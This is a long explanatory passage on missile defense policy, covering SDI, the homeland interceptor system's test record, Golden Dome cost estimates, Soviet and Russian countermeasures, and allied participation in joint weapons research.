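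The president had set the 2004 deadline. To meet it, the Pentagon exempted the program from its usual "fly before you buy" rule, and the Missile Defense Agency used designs that often existed only as prototypes. The agency installed most of the interceptors before their design had succeeded in any interception test. Pentagon officials later acknowledged that the schedule had caused serious design and reliability problems.

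### Boost, midcourse and terminal

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, explains what a defender can try in each of the flight's three phases.

In the boost phase, the missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile is easy to see and has not yet released decoys, but an interceptor must already be close by. North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. If the defenders need 65 seconds to detect it and work out where it is going, and must hit it by the 285th second, the interceptor has 220 seconds to reach the missile. The newer, solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, which leaves the interceptor about two minutes.

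The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, as the warhead coasts through space. Defenders have more time, but there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release dozens of balloons that look like warheads or, more easily, put the warhead inside a balloon too. All these objects appear to the interceptor's sensor only as points of light until a few seconds before impact.

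In the terminal phase, below about 100 kilometers, air resistance separates the light decoys from the warhead. But this phase lasts less than a minute, so interceptors must be very near whatever they protect. They can defend a base or a city, but defending the whole country would require a great many sites.

### Lasers and Brilliant Pebbles

SDI's planners wanted to destroy missiles in the boost phase, before one missile could release ten warheads and a cloud of decoys. Lasers seemed ideal because their beams travel at the speed of light. In a 1987 American Physical Society study, physicists with access to secret research concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive work just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could be effective. The best lasers of one leading type were about 100 times too weak.

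SDI officials called the study too pessimistic. It did not cover small guided rockets, which the Pentagon had by then chosen for its first phase, so it was a stronger argument against Reagan's original vision than against the Pentagon's plan at the time. The physicists' caution about lasers was justified. In 2025 the American Physical Society reported widespread agreement that lasers able to destroy ICBMs in the boost phase would not be feasible within 15 years.

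The orbiting garages meant to hold the rockets would have been easy targets for anti-satellite weapons, so in the late 1980s SDI's managers adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for separate interceptors, each with its own sensors. The program flew three tests between 1990 and 1992, and Bateman describes all of them as failures to varying degrees. In the third, the rocket carrying the equipment failed less than a minute after launch. That failure is weak evidence against the interceptor itself, but the interceptor never worked as planned in any of the tests. The Clinton administration then cut the program's funding.

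### The homeland system's record

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now deployed to defend the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, and the American Physical Society expects it to cost around $90 billion in total. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 meters long, which steers itself into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision.

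The interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. They missed three times in a row between January 2010 and July 2013, then hit in all four tests from 2014 to 2023. Supporters emphasize the later results, which came after engineers corrected faults in the kill vehicle, but those are only four tests. Even if all 20 tests had been alike, 11 hits would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about one-third to three-quarters.

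The tests were also easier than stopping a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the agency chose a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the kill vehicle in advance with information about the difference. As of 2021, the agency had never included more complex decoys. It has tested firing more than one interceptor at a target only once, when it used two.

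Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency and the Pentagon's testers say more frequent tests would require more staff and better ranges. The agency also argues that successful tests discourage other countries from acquiring missiles by showing that its defenses can defeat the missiles. That may be true, but it gives the agency a reason to avoid tests it might fail.

The American Physical Society concluded that, within 15 years, the system can't be expected to reliably defend against more than the simplest attacks. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) was somewhat more positive in its fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. The office judged that the system had demonstrated it could defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its sensors were working. It also listed the need for more realistic targets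 among the program's main challenges.

These judgments are closer than they seem, since the physicists accept that the system may have some capability against one or a few missiles with simple decoys. The main disagreement is over what to expect from North Korea. American intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that emerging missile powers would have several kinds of countermeasure, including balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested ICBMs. North Korea began those tests in 2017, but it is not publicly known what decoys it has.

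Supporters add that a defense can be useful without being reliable. A country considering an attack with one or two missiles can't be sure they will get through, and an American president with some protection may be harder to blackmail. The American Physical Society excluded such arguments from its study. The arguments are reasonable, but they support a much smaller claim than Reagan's.

### Why more interceptors may not help

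If each interceptor has a chance p of success and the defenders fire k of them at every warhead, the chance of stopping all of m warheads is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^m

If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target, slightly below the test record, and the defenders fire four at each warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. The defenders therefore stop a single warhead about 94 percent of the time. The chance of stopping every warhead falls to 72 percent against five and 52 percent against ten.

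As with the air strikes of 1991, though, the shots may not be independent. If four interceptors have the same design flaw, or all of them take the same balloon for the warhead, the fourth shot is no better than the first. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy's decoys defeat every shot. Every result then has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| Warheads | All stopped, independent shots | All stopped, with a 20% chance that decoys work |
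|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 72% | 58% |
| 10 | 52% | 42% |

Firing eight interceptors at each of five warheads would raise the middle figure from 72 to 98 percent. With the decoys, it would reach only 78 percent, and no number of interceptors could raise it above 80. The 20 percent is invented, because nobody outside the governments concerned can estimate the real value, but any weakness shared by all the interceptors would impose a similar limit.

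Decoys also use up interceptors. With 44 interceptors and four shots at each object, the defenders can engage 11 objects. Five missiles that each release one warhead and one convincing decoy present ten objects, just within that limit. A second decoy on each missile would raise the total to 15 objects and require 60 interceptors. The Pentagon plans to add 21 interceptors of a new type, each with several kill vehicles, from about 2028. It estimated that the new program would cost $18 billion for 31 interceptors, including ten for tests, or about $580 million each.

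A defense could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only if the first missed. This works only if the sensors can tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, so the defense still has to solve the original problem of telling warheads from decoys.

### Regional defenses

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have a much better record, though an early claim about them was exaggerated. The Patriot, which the Army had designed to shoot down aircraft and then modified, defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. That February, President George H. W. Bush told Patriot factory workers that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general told Congress the next year that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

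By then the Army was claiming success in about 70 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The real rate may have been higher than what GAO could confirm, but the Army had too little data to prove its own figures. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television film of the engagements and suspected that the true rate was close to zero.

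Later systems were far better. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days, and Israeli officials said Israeli and American defenses had an interception rate of about 86 percent. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate such a figure, but the missiles killed only about 30 people, which suggests the defenses stopped most of the ones heading for towns. DOT&E counts the war as a real-world demonstration that American regional defenses can operate over a sustained period.

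The same success rate would be much less reassuring against nuclear weapons. If each of five warheads had an 86 percent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all five would be 47 percent. A conventional missile that gets through may destroy a building, so a defense that stops most of them saves many lives. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead over a large city could kill a million people. Shorter-range missiles are also slower, and many are intercepted at low altitudes, after the air has removed light decoys.

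Even a successful regional defense can run out of interceptors. According to press reports, American forces fired up to 150 Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptors during the twelve days of fighting. That was about a quarter of the stock, and the factory was then delivering only about a dozen a year. American forces were fighting Iran again in 2026, and the defense bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee released that November includes $32 billion for more defensive interceptors, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Unlike most spending on homeland defense, this is a capability-driven change, because the weapons had worked and commanders wanted more.

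### What Golden Dome would cost

In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, whom he put in charge, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion over ten years. A year after Trump's announcement, the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

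The program's design is secret, so CBO estimated the cost of a system that would meet the January 2025 order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes four layers of interceptors, one in space and three on the surface, with sensors and communications to connect them. The space layer accounts for about 60 percent of the total cost. That layer would have 7,800 satellites to engage up to ten ICBMs launched almost at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

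Stopping ten missiles takes so many satellites because each satellite orbits the Earth, and at any moment nearly all are too far away to help. They also have to fly low to reach a missile in time, and the thin air at that height brings them down after about five years. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion. Replacing them every five years means buying the full set four times in two decades, for about $690 billion. Development and operation bring the total for the space layer to $743 billion.

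The American Physical Society had earlier estimated that stopping ten Hwasong-15s would take about 5,500 interceptors in orbit if the defenders took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Stopping ten of the faster Hwasong-18s would take about 36,000. CBO's number is between the two, though it uses different assumptions.

Even this system would not do what Trump ordered. CBO expects a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm it. CBO says the system would "fully engage" a smaller attack, but warns that this is "not the same as 'fully defeat'" because no defense works every time (quoted in DefenseScoop 2026).

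### Why the Pentagon's figure is so much lower

The gap is partly because the Pentagon's estimate covers ten years and CBO's covers 20. CBO suggested that the Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system, or may expect other parts of the defense budget to pay for some of the interceptors. A similar gap appeared in 2000. Boese (2000) reported in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* that the Pentagon had for months put the cost of deploying a limited defense at $12.7 billion. New official estimates, which covered longer periods and in one case a larger system, were three to five times as high.

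Space interceptors matter most to the comparison. Without them, CBO's total falls to $448 billion, but the system would no longer match the order, which specifically calls for them. Guetlein has told Congress that he won't put them into production unless they are affordable. He responded to CBO, "They're not estimating what we're building," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He also said that CBO had not consulted his office.

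CBO largely agrees with the first point. David Mosher, its director of national security analysis, said in August 2026 that Congress had asked for the cost of the order, and that CBO could not have priced the actual design because outsiders didn't know what it was. On the second point, Mosher said CBO had asked for briefings but could not get a meeting. Both men may therefore be right about cost, but the $185 billion can't be the price of what Trump ordered unless space interceptors become far cheaper.

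The 5,500 interceptors in the American Physical Society's analysis would weigh about 3,300 tonnes with their supporting equipment, and building and launching them at traditional military prices would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. SpaceX's plans for Starlink, its network of internet satellites, implied a cost of about $3 million per tonne for hardware and launch. At that price, the interceptors would cost about $10 billion. But an interceptor needs a rocket engine, a precise sensor and very high reliability, and the Society knew of no Pentagon program that had achieved commercial savings on this scale. Even at the lower price, the defense would pay about $1 billion for each missile it had to stop, while an additional missile might cost the attacker $20 million.

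### Golden Dome narrows its goal

In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public account of what the program would do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will combine existing systems to defend against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. A second stage, using new technologies such as lasers, is due in 2035, six years after Trump leaves office. The 2028 goal is closer to the goals of 1991 or 2002 than to the one in the January 2025 order, which officials have not withdrawn.

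Some of the technical work is on schedule. In August, 12 companies passed the first of four stages in a prize competition for space interceptors. That stage involved ground tests of components, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. The program office says tests of its command and control system went very well, but it has published few details.

Golden Dome's institutions are further along than its weapons. *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army has "earmarked" an air defense unit for the program. In mid-November, deputy director Marcia Holmes said the program's office had already committed all of its money. She also said she was not concerned about the continuing resolution (CR), the temporary law then holding government spending at the previous year's level. A week later, the White House asked Congress to add $5 billion for Golden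 Dome to the next CR. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) quotes the White House's explanation that the program would otherwise "be unable to continue production".

The uncertainty comes from how the administration chose to pay for the program. For fiscal 2027 it asked for only $398 million through the regular defense budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-time bill, which Congress may never pass. In November Senate appropriators criticized this approach, noted the gap between CBO's figure and those they had received, and demanded an independent cost estimate. But DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that they also proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. If their bill passes, Golden Dome will get just over half of what the administration wanted, but through permanent budget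 lines, which are much more likely to outlast the president who began the program.

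## Why adversaries respond to weapons that may never work

Leaders who expect to face a promised weapon have to decide how to respond years before anyone knows whether it will work. They may fund a response even if they think the weapon will probably fail. Soviet leaders faced this decision twice in the 1980s, once over an American plan to destroy tanks far behind the front and once over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

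### The arithmetic of a hedge

A simple example shows why such a precaution, or hedge, can make sense. Suppose a government thinks its rival's missile defense has a 5 percent chance of working. The government would suffer a loss it values at 100 if it did nothing and the defense worked, but it can prevent that loss by spending 3 on better missiles. The average loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so spending 3 is the better choice, even though the spending will probably prove unnecessary.

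More generally, a precaution is worthwhile if

p × L × e > C

where p is the government's estimate of the chance that the weapon works, L is the loss if it does, e is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, and C is the cost. In the example e is 1, so the precaution pays whenever p is above 3 percent. If better missiles would prevent only half the loss, the average saving falls to 2.5, and the government should keep its money.

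The example assumes that the government cares only about the average result, that its preparations don't provoke the rival into something worse, and that it has to decide now. If the government can instead wait until it knows whether the defense works, and still has time to act, it spends the 3 in only 5 percent of cases, for an average of 0.15. Even if keeping that option open requires spending 0.5 on research, the average total is 0.65 instead of 3.

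The formula uses the government's estimate of p, and the rival can raise that estimate with a confident speech, without changing the weapon. The people who supply the estimates may also have a stake in them. A weapons designer who would be paid the 3 under a contract has good reason to give high estimates of both the chance and the loss.

### Assault Breaker

In 1978 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military technology for the Pentagon, began Assault Breaker, a project to destroy the later waves of a Soviet tank offensive with non-nuclear weapons before they reached the front. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) traces part of the idea to Leland Strom, a DARPA radar expert. In 1975 he suggested attacking tanks much as air defenses attack aircraft, with a radar that tracks the target and guides a missile to it.

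An airborne radar called Pave Mover would pick out vehicles moving far behind the front. A center on the ground would compare its reports with other intelligence and order a launch. Because the tanks would keep moving, the radar would send course corrections to the missile in flight. The missile would release submunitions over the tanks, small weapons that search for targets by themselves. One type detected a tank by its heat and flew into it. Another, the Skeet, fired a slug of metal at the tank from above.

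The trials had mixed results. Submunitions guided by short-wavelength radar failed, and DARPA dropped them in 1980. The final trials, at White Sands in New Mexico in late 1982, included several failures before five heat-seeking submunitions each hit a different tank. The tanks were stationary, a radar on the ground stood in for the airborne one, and another type of submunition, the Skeet, hit nothing. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* is more favorable, describing a successful demonstration in late 1981 that combined radar, missiles and submunitions against tanks ninety miles away. Van Atta and colleagues' more detailed account doesn't suggest that all the parts ever worked together against moving tanks.

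In February 1981, GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* warned Congress that the Pentagon still had to prove the concept feasible and assess whether it was affordable and worth its cost. The Pentagon also needed a way for the Army and the Air Force to develop and operate the system together, which it never found. The Army would have depended on an Air Force radar to aim its missiles, and the Air Force would have had to spend time finding the Army's targets. Long-range missiles also competed for money with the tanks and fighters the two services were buying, and one senior general told a DARPA manager that the Army didn't like missiles.

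The Pentagon set up a joint office to develop one missile for two services, but the Air Force withdrew its staff in September 1984, and each service developed its own. The estimated price of the Air Force's missile rose from $728,000 in 1986 to more than $2 million in 1994, and the Pentagon cancelled it.

Some of the parts reached the armed forces. Pave Mover led to the JSTARS radar aircraft, two of which tracked Iraqi columns in the 1991 Gulf War while still in development. The Army also fired 32 of its new missiles in that war, but they carried bomblets for softer targets, such as air-defense sites. The Pentagon cancelled the version designed to destroy tanks in 2003. The Air Force put Skeets into an air-dropped bomb after the Soviet tank threat had gone.

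### The reconnaissance-strike complex

NATO built a plan on the same idea. General Bernard Rogers, its supreme commander in Europe, proposed Follow-on Forces Attack, which called for striking Soviet reinforcements one, two and three days before they could reach the front. According to War on the Rocks, joint Army and Air Force attacks would reach 150 kilometers behind the Soviet front line, and Air Force attacks up to 300. When NATO adopted the plan in November 1984, it still lacked suitable ground-launched missiles and a reliable way to find moving vehicles at night or through cloud.

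*The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* dates similar discussions among Soviet officers to the mid-1970s, before Western armies had settled on their own doctrines for deep attack. Soviet theorists saw a third revolution in twentieth-century warfare, after mechanization and nuclear weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, argued that new technology would enable an army to "see and to strike deep", and that doing so would require new kinds of organization. He and his colleagues also revived a Soviet theory from the 1930s about attacking an enemy's front and rear at the same time.

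Assault Breaker gave Soviet military theorists an example of the sensors, command systems and long-range weapons they had in mind. From 1983, Soviet military journals discussed the reconnaissance-strike complex at length and attributed it to the American military, and the Soviet military dictionary called it a foreign term. American specialists treated it as a Soviet invention because they knew of no equivalent in their own military vocabulary.

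Soviet officers overrated American progress. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter of a 1987 study for Congress, quotes Major General I. Vorob'yev, who wrote in November 1985 that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target. He described it as if it were in service, although the final trials had ended three years earlier and the Air Force had left the joint missile project a year earlier. American sources cited in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* also thought the Soviets gave the United States far more credit than it deserved.

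Some of the alarm was propaganda. Soviet newspapers used the plan to portray NATO as aggressive, to divide Europeans from Americans and to justify Soviet military spending. But the General Staff's classified journal also ran many articles on Western technology, and in a large exercise in 1983, Soviet troops practiced defending themselves against precision weapons and attacking the enemy's reconnaissance-strike complexes, which NATO did not yet have. The officers expected these systems too early, but the Gulf War showed that they were closer to right about how warfare would change.

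Several Soviet precautions were fairly cheap. The Soviets could spread out and camouflage their rear forces, speed up decisions, and give junior officers more independence. They could also put more strength into the first wave. In 1981 they exercised the operational maneuver group, an armored force that would break into NATO's rear early in a war, before NATO could attack it on the way to the front. One Western officer complained in 1984 that Moscow seemed to be making its follow-on forces less important just as NATO was being asked to spend large sums on attacking them.

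The Soviet Union could not afford the expensive part of its response, a reconnaissance-strike force. War on the Rocks reports that Ogarkov recommended a "strategic pause" in buying weapons after learning of the American advances, while *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* says the General Staff asked for larger budgets. Both could be true if the aim was to buy fewer tanks and more electronics. Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984 after years of disputes with the defense minister, and the Soviet economy never produced the new equipment in the quantities he wanted.

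### Doubts in Moscow and money for the design bureaus

Soviet scientists were skeptical of SDI from the start. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the official response mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defense-industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soon after Reagan's March 1983 speech, the government's Military Industrial Commission asked a group led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess laser and particle-beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

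The Soviet leadership nevertheless approved a large research effort on July 15, 1985. The goal was to have the technology for a multilayered missile defense ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, without committing to deploy it. The decision created two programs, D-20 and SK-1000. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including the existing system around Moscow. SK-1000 covered space, with projects for anti-satellite lasers, interceptors and mines, and research on stopping missiles from orbit.

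Much of this was older work with a new justification. Engineers had been working on Skif, a satellite armed with a laser, since 1976. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project then under way, even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably saw the program as a way to secure more reliable funding. Velikhov's doubts did not stop the industry, and internal reports recommending further research on beam weapons may have helped its case.

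Soviet weapons design bureaus kept using the American program, SDI, to justify their own projects. In 1987 the only missile bureau with no intercontinental missile in development won approval for one, called Albatros, by offering a gliding warhead that could evade American defenses. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to end work on an anti-satellite weapon to strengthen its position in arms talks. The industry replied that the country would need the weapon against SDI's satellites, and the industry prevailed. The military put the weapon into service in April 1991 and retired it two years later.

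Skif had become an embarrassment to the Soviet government by the time its 80-ton test craft launched in May 1987. The government had ordered an early flight in 1985 to show what Soviet industry could do, but Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March of that year, was now campaigning against weapons in space. Officials had cancelled most of the experiments before the launch. A guidance fault then sent the craft into the Pacific, which probably spared them a diplomatic problem.

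### Why a leaky shield was frightening

Soviet leaders objected strongly to SDI, even if their scientists expected it to fail, partly because a poor defense could still help a country that struck first. If the Soviet Union had 2,000 missiles and an American attack destroyed 95 percent of them, a defense too weak to stop the full force might stop most of the remaining 100. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, lists this first-strike concern among the usual explanations, along with Soviet respect for American ingenuity and fear of losing equal status as a superpower.

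According to Westwick, Soviet officials also feared that SDI's weapons might attack targets on the ground, a concern earlier historians had mostly ignored. The officials called them "space-strike weapons". In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon that could carry out a first strike almost instantly.

This fear had some technical basis. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could burn down a city in minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences, who briefed the State Department the next year, agreed that space-strike weapons were technically feasible. However, they judged lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos, and thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective. American officials concluded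 that they had no reason to build space-strike weapons and said so. But Gorbachev had already told Reagan that neither side could rely on the other's assurances about its intentions. In the hedging formula, this fear increased the possible loss, even for someone who thought the chance of success was small.

### Reykjavik and the cheaper answer

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Bateman recounts that Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's promise to share the finished technology, because the United States would not even share its technology for milk factories.

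Two days after the meeting, the Politburo told the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures. By July 1987 they had two programs ready. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was to help missiles get through defenses, with engines that burned out sooner, heat-absorbing coatings, better decoys and gliding warheads. A missile could also rotate in flight so that a laser would not heat one spot for long. Engineers studied a heavy missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defenders eight targets while the engines were still burning.

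The second program, Kontseptsiya-R, brought together weapons for attacking SDI's satellites. Soviet officials put its cost at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the saving, because SK-1000 included many projects that had little to do with SDI. But most of the countermeasures used proven technology, and none required a breakthrough.

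The Soviet Union put none of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. It planned to use them if arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and could add them to the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. This resembled the cheaper option in the hedging example, in which a government pays for research and then waits.

Gorbachev could now worry less about SDI. In February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to it as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in Washington that December. At that meeting he told Reagan, "I think you're wasting money." Roald Sagdeev, a physicist who had advised him, later wrote, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." His remark fits the Soviet programs of 1985 better than the countermeasures of 1987.

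### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Writers such as Peter Schweizer have argued that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford, forcing its leaders to make concessions and eventually accept defeat. Some good evidence supports this. Gorbachev made SDI a central issue at two summits, and at Reykjavik he offered large cuts in offensive weapons in return for limits on SDI. Soviet leaders were worried about the burden of military spending. Some officials also feared that SDI research would widen the American lead in software and sensors, whether or not it produced a shield.

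Podvig finds that Soviet documents contradict some accounts that credit SDI with bringing Moscow back to the arms talks it had left in 1983. Moscow agreed to return before its military had seriously assessed the program, and without changing its main positions. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev withdrew his offers when Reagan would not limit SDI, but Podvig finds no sign that Soviet leaders ever considered trading their missiles for limits on the program. Most of the new Soviet projects never got beyond paper, so they added little to the economic burden. Officials began to talk seriously about moving military money to civilian uses only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

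Kataev's papers are better evidence of weapons programs and negotiating positions than of Gorbachev's private fears. Podvig also warns that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, so he judges the burden mostly by what the industry built and tested.

Westwick thinks Soviet fear of SDI lasted longer than the 1987 treaty suggests. Gorbachev still objected to weapons that could strike the ground in May 1988, and Moscow refused to separate SDI from talks on long-range missiles until September 1989. By then the Americans were turning from lasers to small interceptors that could not threaten targets on the ground. Westwick suggests that without this fear, Reykjavik might have produced radical cuts in nuclear weapons. If he and Podvig are right, SDI delayed the agreements it supposedly forced. SDI may still have added to Soviet leaders' general sense that their country was falling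 behind, but that is much harder to test.

### Russian and Chinese countermeasures

Some of the Soviet hedges outlasted SDI and the Soviet Union. The Albatros missile was cancelled in 1989, but its gliding warhead flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to the defenses that President George W. Bush was building. The weapon, now called Avangard, entered service in December 2019. Officials also briefed President Vladimir Putin on an anti-satellite weapon from the 1985 program in January 2002, a month after Bush gave notice of US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

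In March 2018 Putin presented the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle alongside a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The American interceptors then in place could not have stopped a large attack by Russia, which had well over 1,000 warheads deployed. Russia was therefore probably hedging against defenses the United States might build later, and its weapons designers were probably also using American defenses to win funding, as their predecessors had.

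China has more reason to worry about American missile defense because its arsenal is much smaller. Bateman cites a 2022 study that found SDI is among the American military space programs Chinese defense writers mention most. In 2021 China sent a glide vehicle around the world on a path that could bring a warhead toward the United States from the south, avoiding the main defenses against missiles coming over the Arctic. Chinese officials said the test was of a reusable spacecraft. Missile defense is a plausible motive for such weapons and for China's growing nuclear force, but rivalry with the United States in Asia would give China reasons to expand that force anyway.

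Russia and China objected to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, before it had a settled design. In a joint statement in May 2025 they called it "deeply destabilizing", and later that month China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to abandon it. A Kremlin spokesman was milder, saying the plan was a matter for the United States. In September Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. He warned that putting interceptors in space could undo the offer.

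The expiration of New START in February 2026 removed the legal barrier to Russia's cheapest hedge against Golden Dome, which is to put more warheads on the missiles it already has. Russia has spare warheads in storage, so it can wait to see whether Golden Dome works. China has to build both missiles and warheads. To have a response ready by 2035, when Golden Dome's second stage is due, it has to start before anyone knows whether the space interceptors can hit a missile.

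## How unfinished weapons change alliances

Allies have to respond to promised weapons too. An allied government can take part in the research, adopt the technical standards, or allow the equipment on its soil, and it can gain from any of these even if the weapon disappoints. Research brings contracts and know-how, common standards make its radios compatible with American ones, and hosting usually brings American troops. These arrangements also create new sources of disagreement between the ally and the United States.

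### A shield for America, contracts for Europe

Reagan did not consult his allies before announcing SDI in March 1983. Thomas Niles, then a senior State Department official for Europe, said in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that Europeans at first saw the plan as a serious threat to NATO. The alliance relied on an American promise to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks overran West Germany. Europeans feared that an America protected by its own missile defense would lose interest in keeping that promise and retreat into what Niles called a "Fortress America".

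The British also complained that they were trying to get money through Parliament for new submarine-launched nuclear missiles while Reagan was talking about making such missiles obsolete. Roger Harrison, who handled military affairs at the American embassy in London, reported the Foreign Office's dismay to Washington. His superior in Washington shared some of the doubts and asked him for as much negative reaction as he could find. The superior later fell in line with the White House, but Harrison kept sending negative reports.

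The fear that America would abandon Europe once it was safe behind its missile shield depended on the shield working, and many Europeans didn't believe it would. They also resented the lack of consultation, regardless of whether the technology worked. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher dealt with part of that grievance at Camp David in December 1984, when Reagan agreed that any deployment would be a matter for negotiation. She supported the research from then on.

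In March 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger invited the allies to take part in SDI research and gave them 60 days to answer. Britain signed an agreement that December. West Germany, Israel and Italy followed in 1986 and Japan in 1987. France refused, and President François Mitterrand promoted Eureka, a European program for civilian technology, as an alternative. France had other reasons for wanting Eureka, including Europe's lag behind Japan in electronics, but the timing suggests that SDI helped to create the program, which still exists.

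The British defense secretary, Michael Heseltine, had asked for a guarantee of $1.5 billion in contracts, almost 6 percent of the $26 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on SDI over five years. Weinberger refused to guarantee any amount. In the first few years, British companies and laboratories won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. American secrecy and export rules kept foreigners out of much of the work, and in 1987 Congress barred SDI contracts with foreign firms unless American firms could not reasonably do the job.

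Israel did much better than the Europeans because it wanted a defense against its neighbors' shorter-range missiles, a far easier problem than the one Reagan had set. From 1988 the United States paid most of the development cost of the Arrow interceptor, which entered Israeli service in 2000. The agreements with the Europeans did more to calm the dispute than to bring them money. Niles thought "some development contracts" had eventually settled it, but that "the damage was never fully overcome".

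### Japan's share of an interceptor

Japan got more from joint research because it contributed to a specific missile. In August 1998 a North Korean rocket flew over Japan, and the next year Japan and the United States began joint research on a larger version of the SM-3, the interceptor that American warships fire at ballistic missiles outside the atmosphere. The ships fire it using Aegis, a combat system that links their radar, computers and launchers.

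Earlier versions of the SM-3 are 13.5 inches wide above a 21-inch booster. The joint version, Block IIA, is 21 inches wide along its whole length, so it holds more fuel, flies faster and carries a larger kill vehicle. Japan funded a significant share of the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025).

In December 2004, before the new missile existed, Japan exempted missile defense work with the United States from its near-total ban on arms exports. The missile, SM-3 Block IIA, made its first successful interception in 2017. The exemption was therefore based partly on a promise, although older SM-3s had already hit targets in tests. Even if Block IIA had failed, Japanese firms would have learned to build its rocket motors and nose cone, and the government would have had a legal route for joint weapons projects.

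Japan and the United States are now repeating the arrangement with the Glide Phase Interceptor, which is meant to stop hypersonic weapons as they maneuver toward their targets. Japan will pay for and develop the rocket motor assemblies and control systems, while the United States remains responsible for the overall design. The Missile Defense Agency told Congress that it planned to deliver the weapon in 2034, and until then Japan will receive only work for its engineers.

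### What it costs to connect

During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, some allied aircraft lacked secure radios that worked with American ones, so crews had to talk over unencrypted channels that the Serbs could listen to. Experiences like this gave European governments a practical reason to take network-centric warfare seriously, whatever they thought of the theory.

In November 2003 nine NATO members, including the United States, agreed to pay for a study of how to link the alliance's forces. The resulting policy was called NATO Network Enabled Capability. Each country would keep its own systems and make them compatible, instead of NATO buying one large network. A Norwegian sensor report, for example, would be able to reach a Dutch pilot through several national networks.

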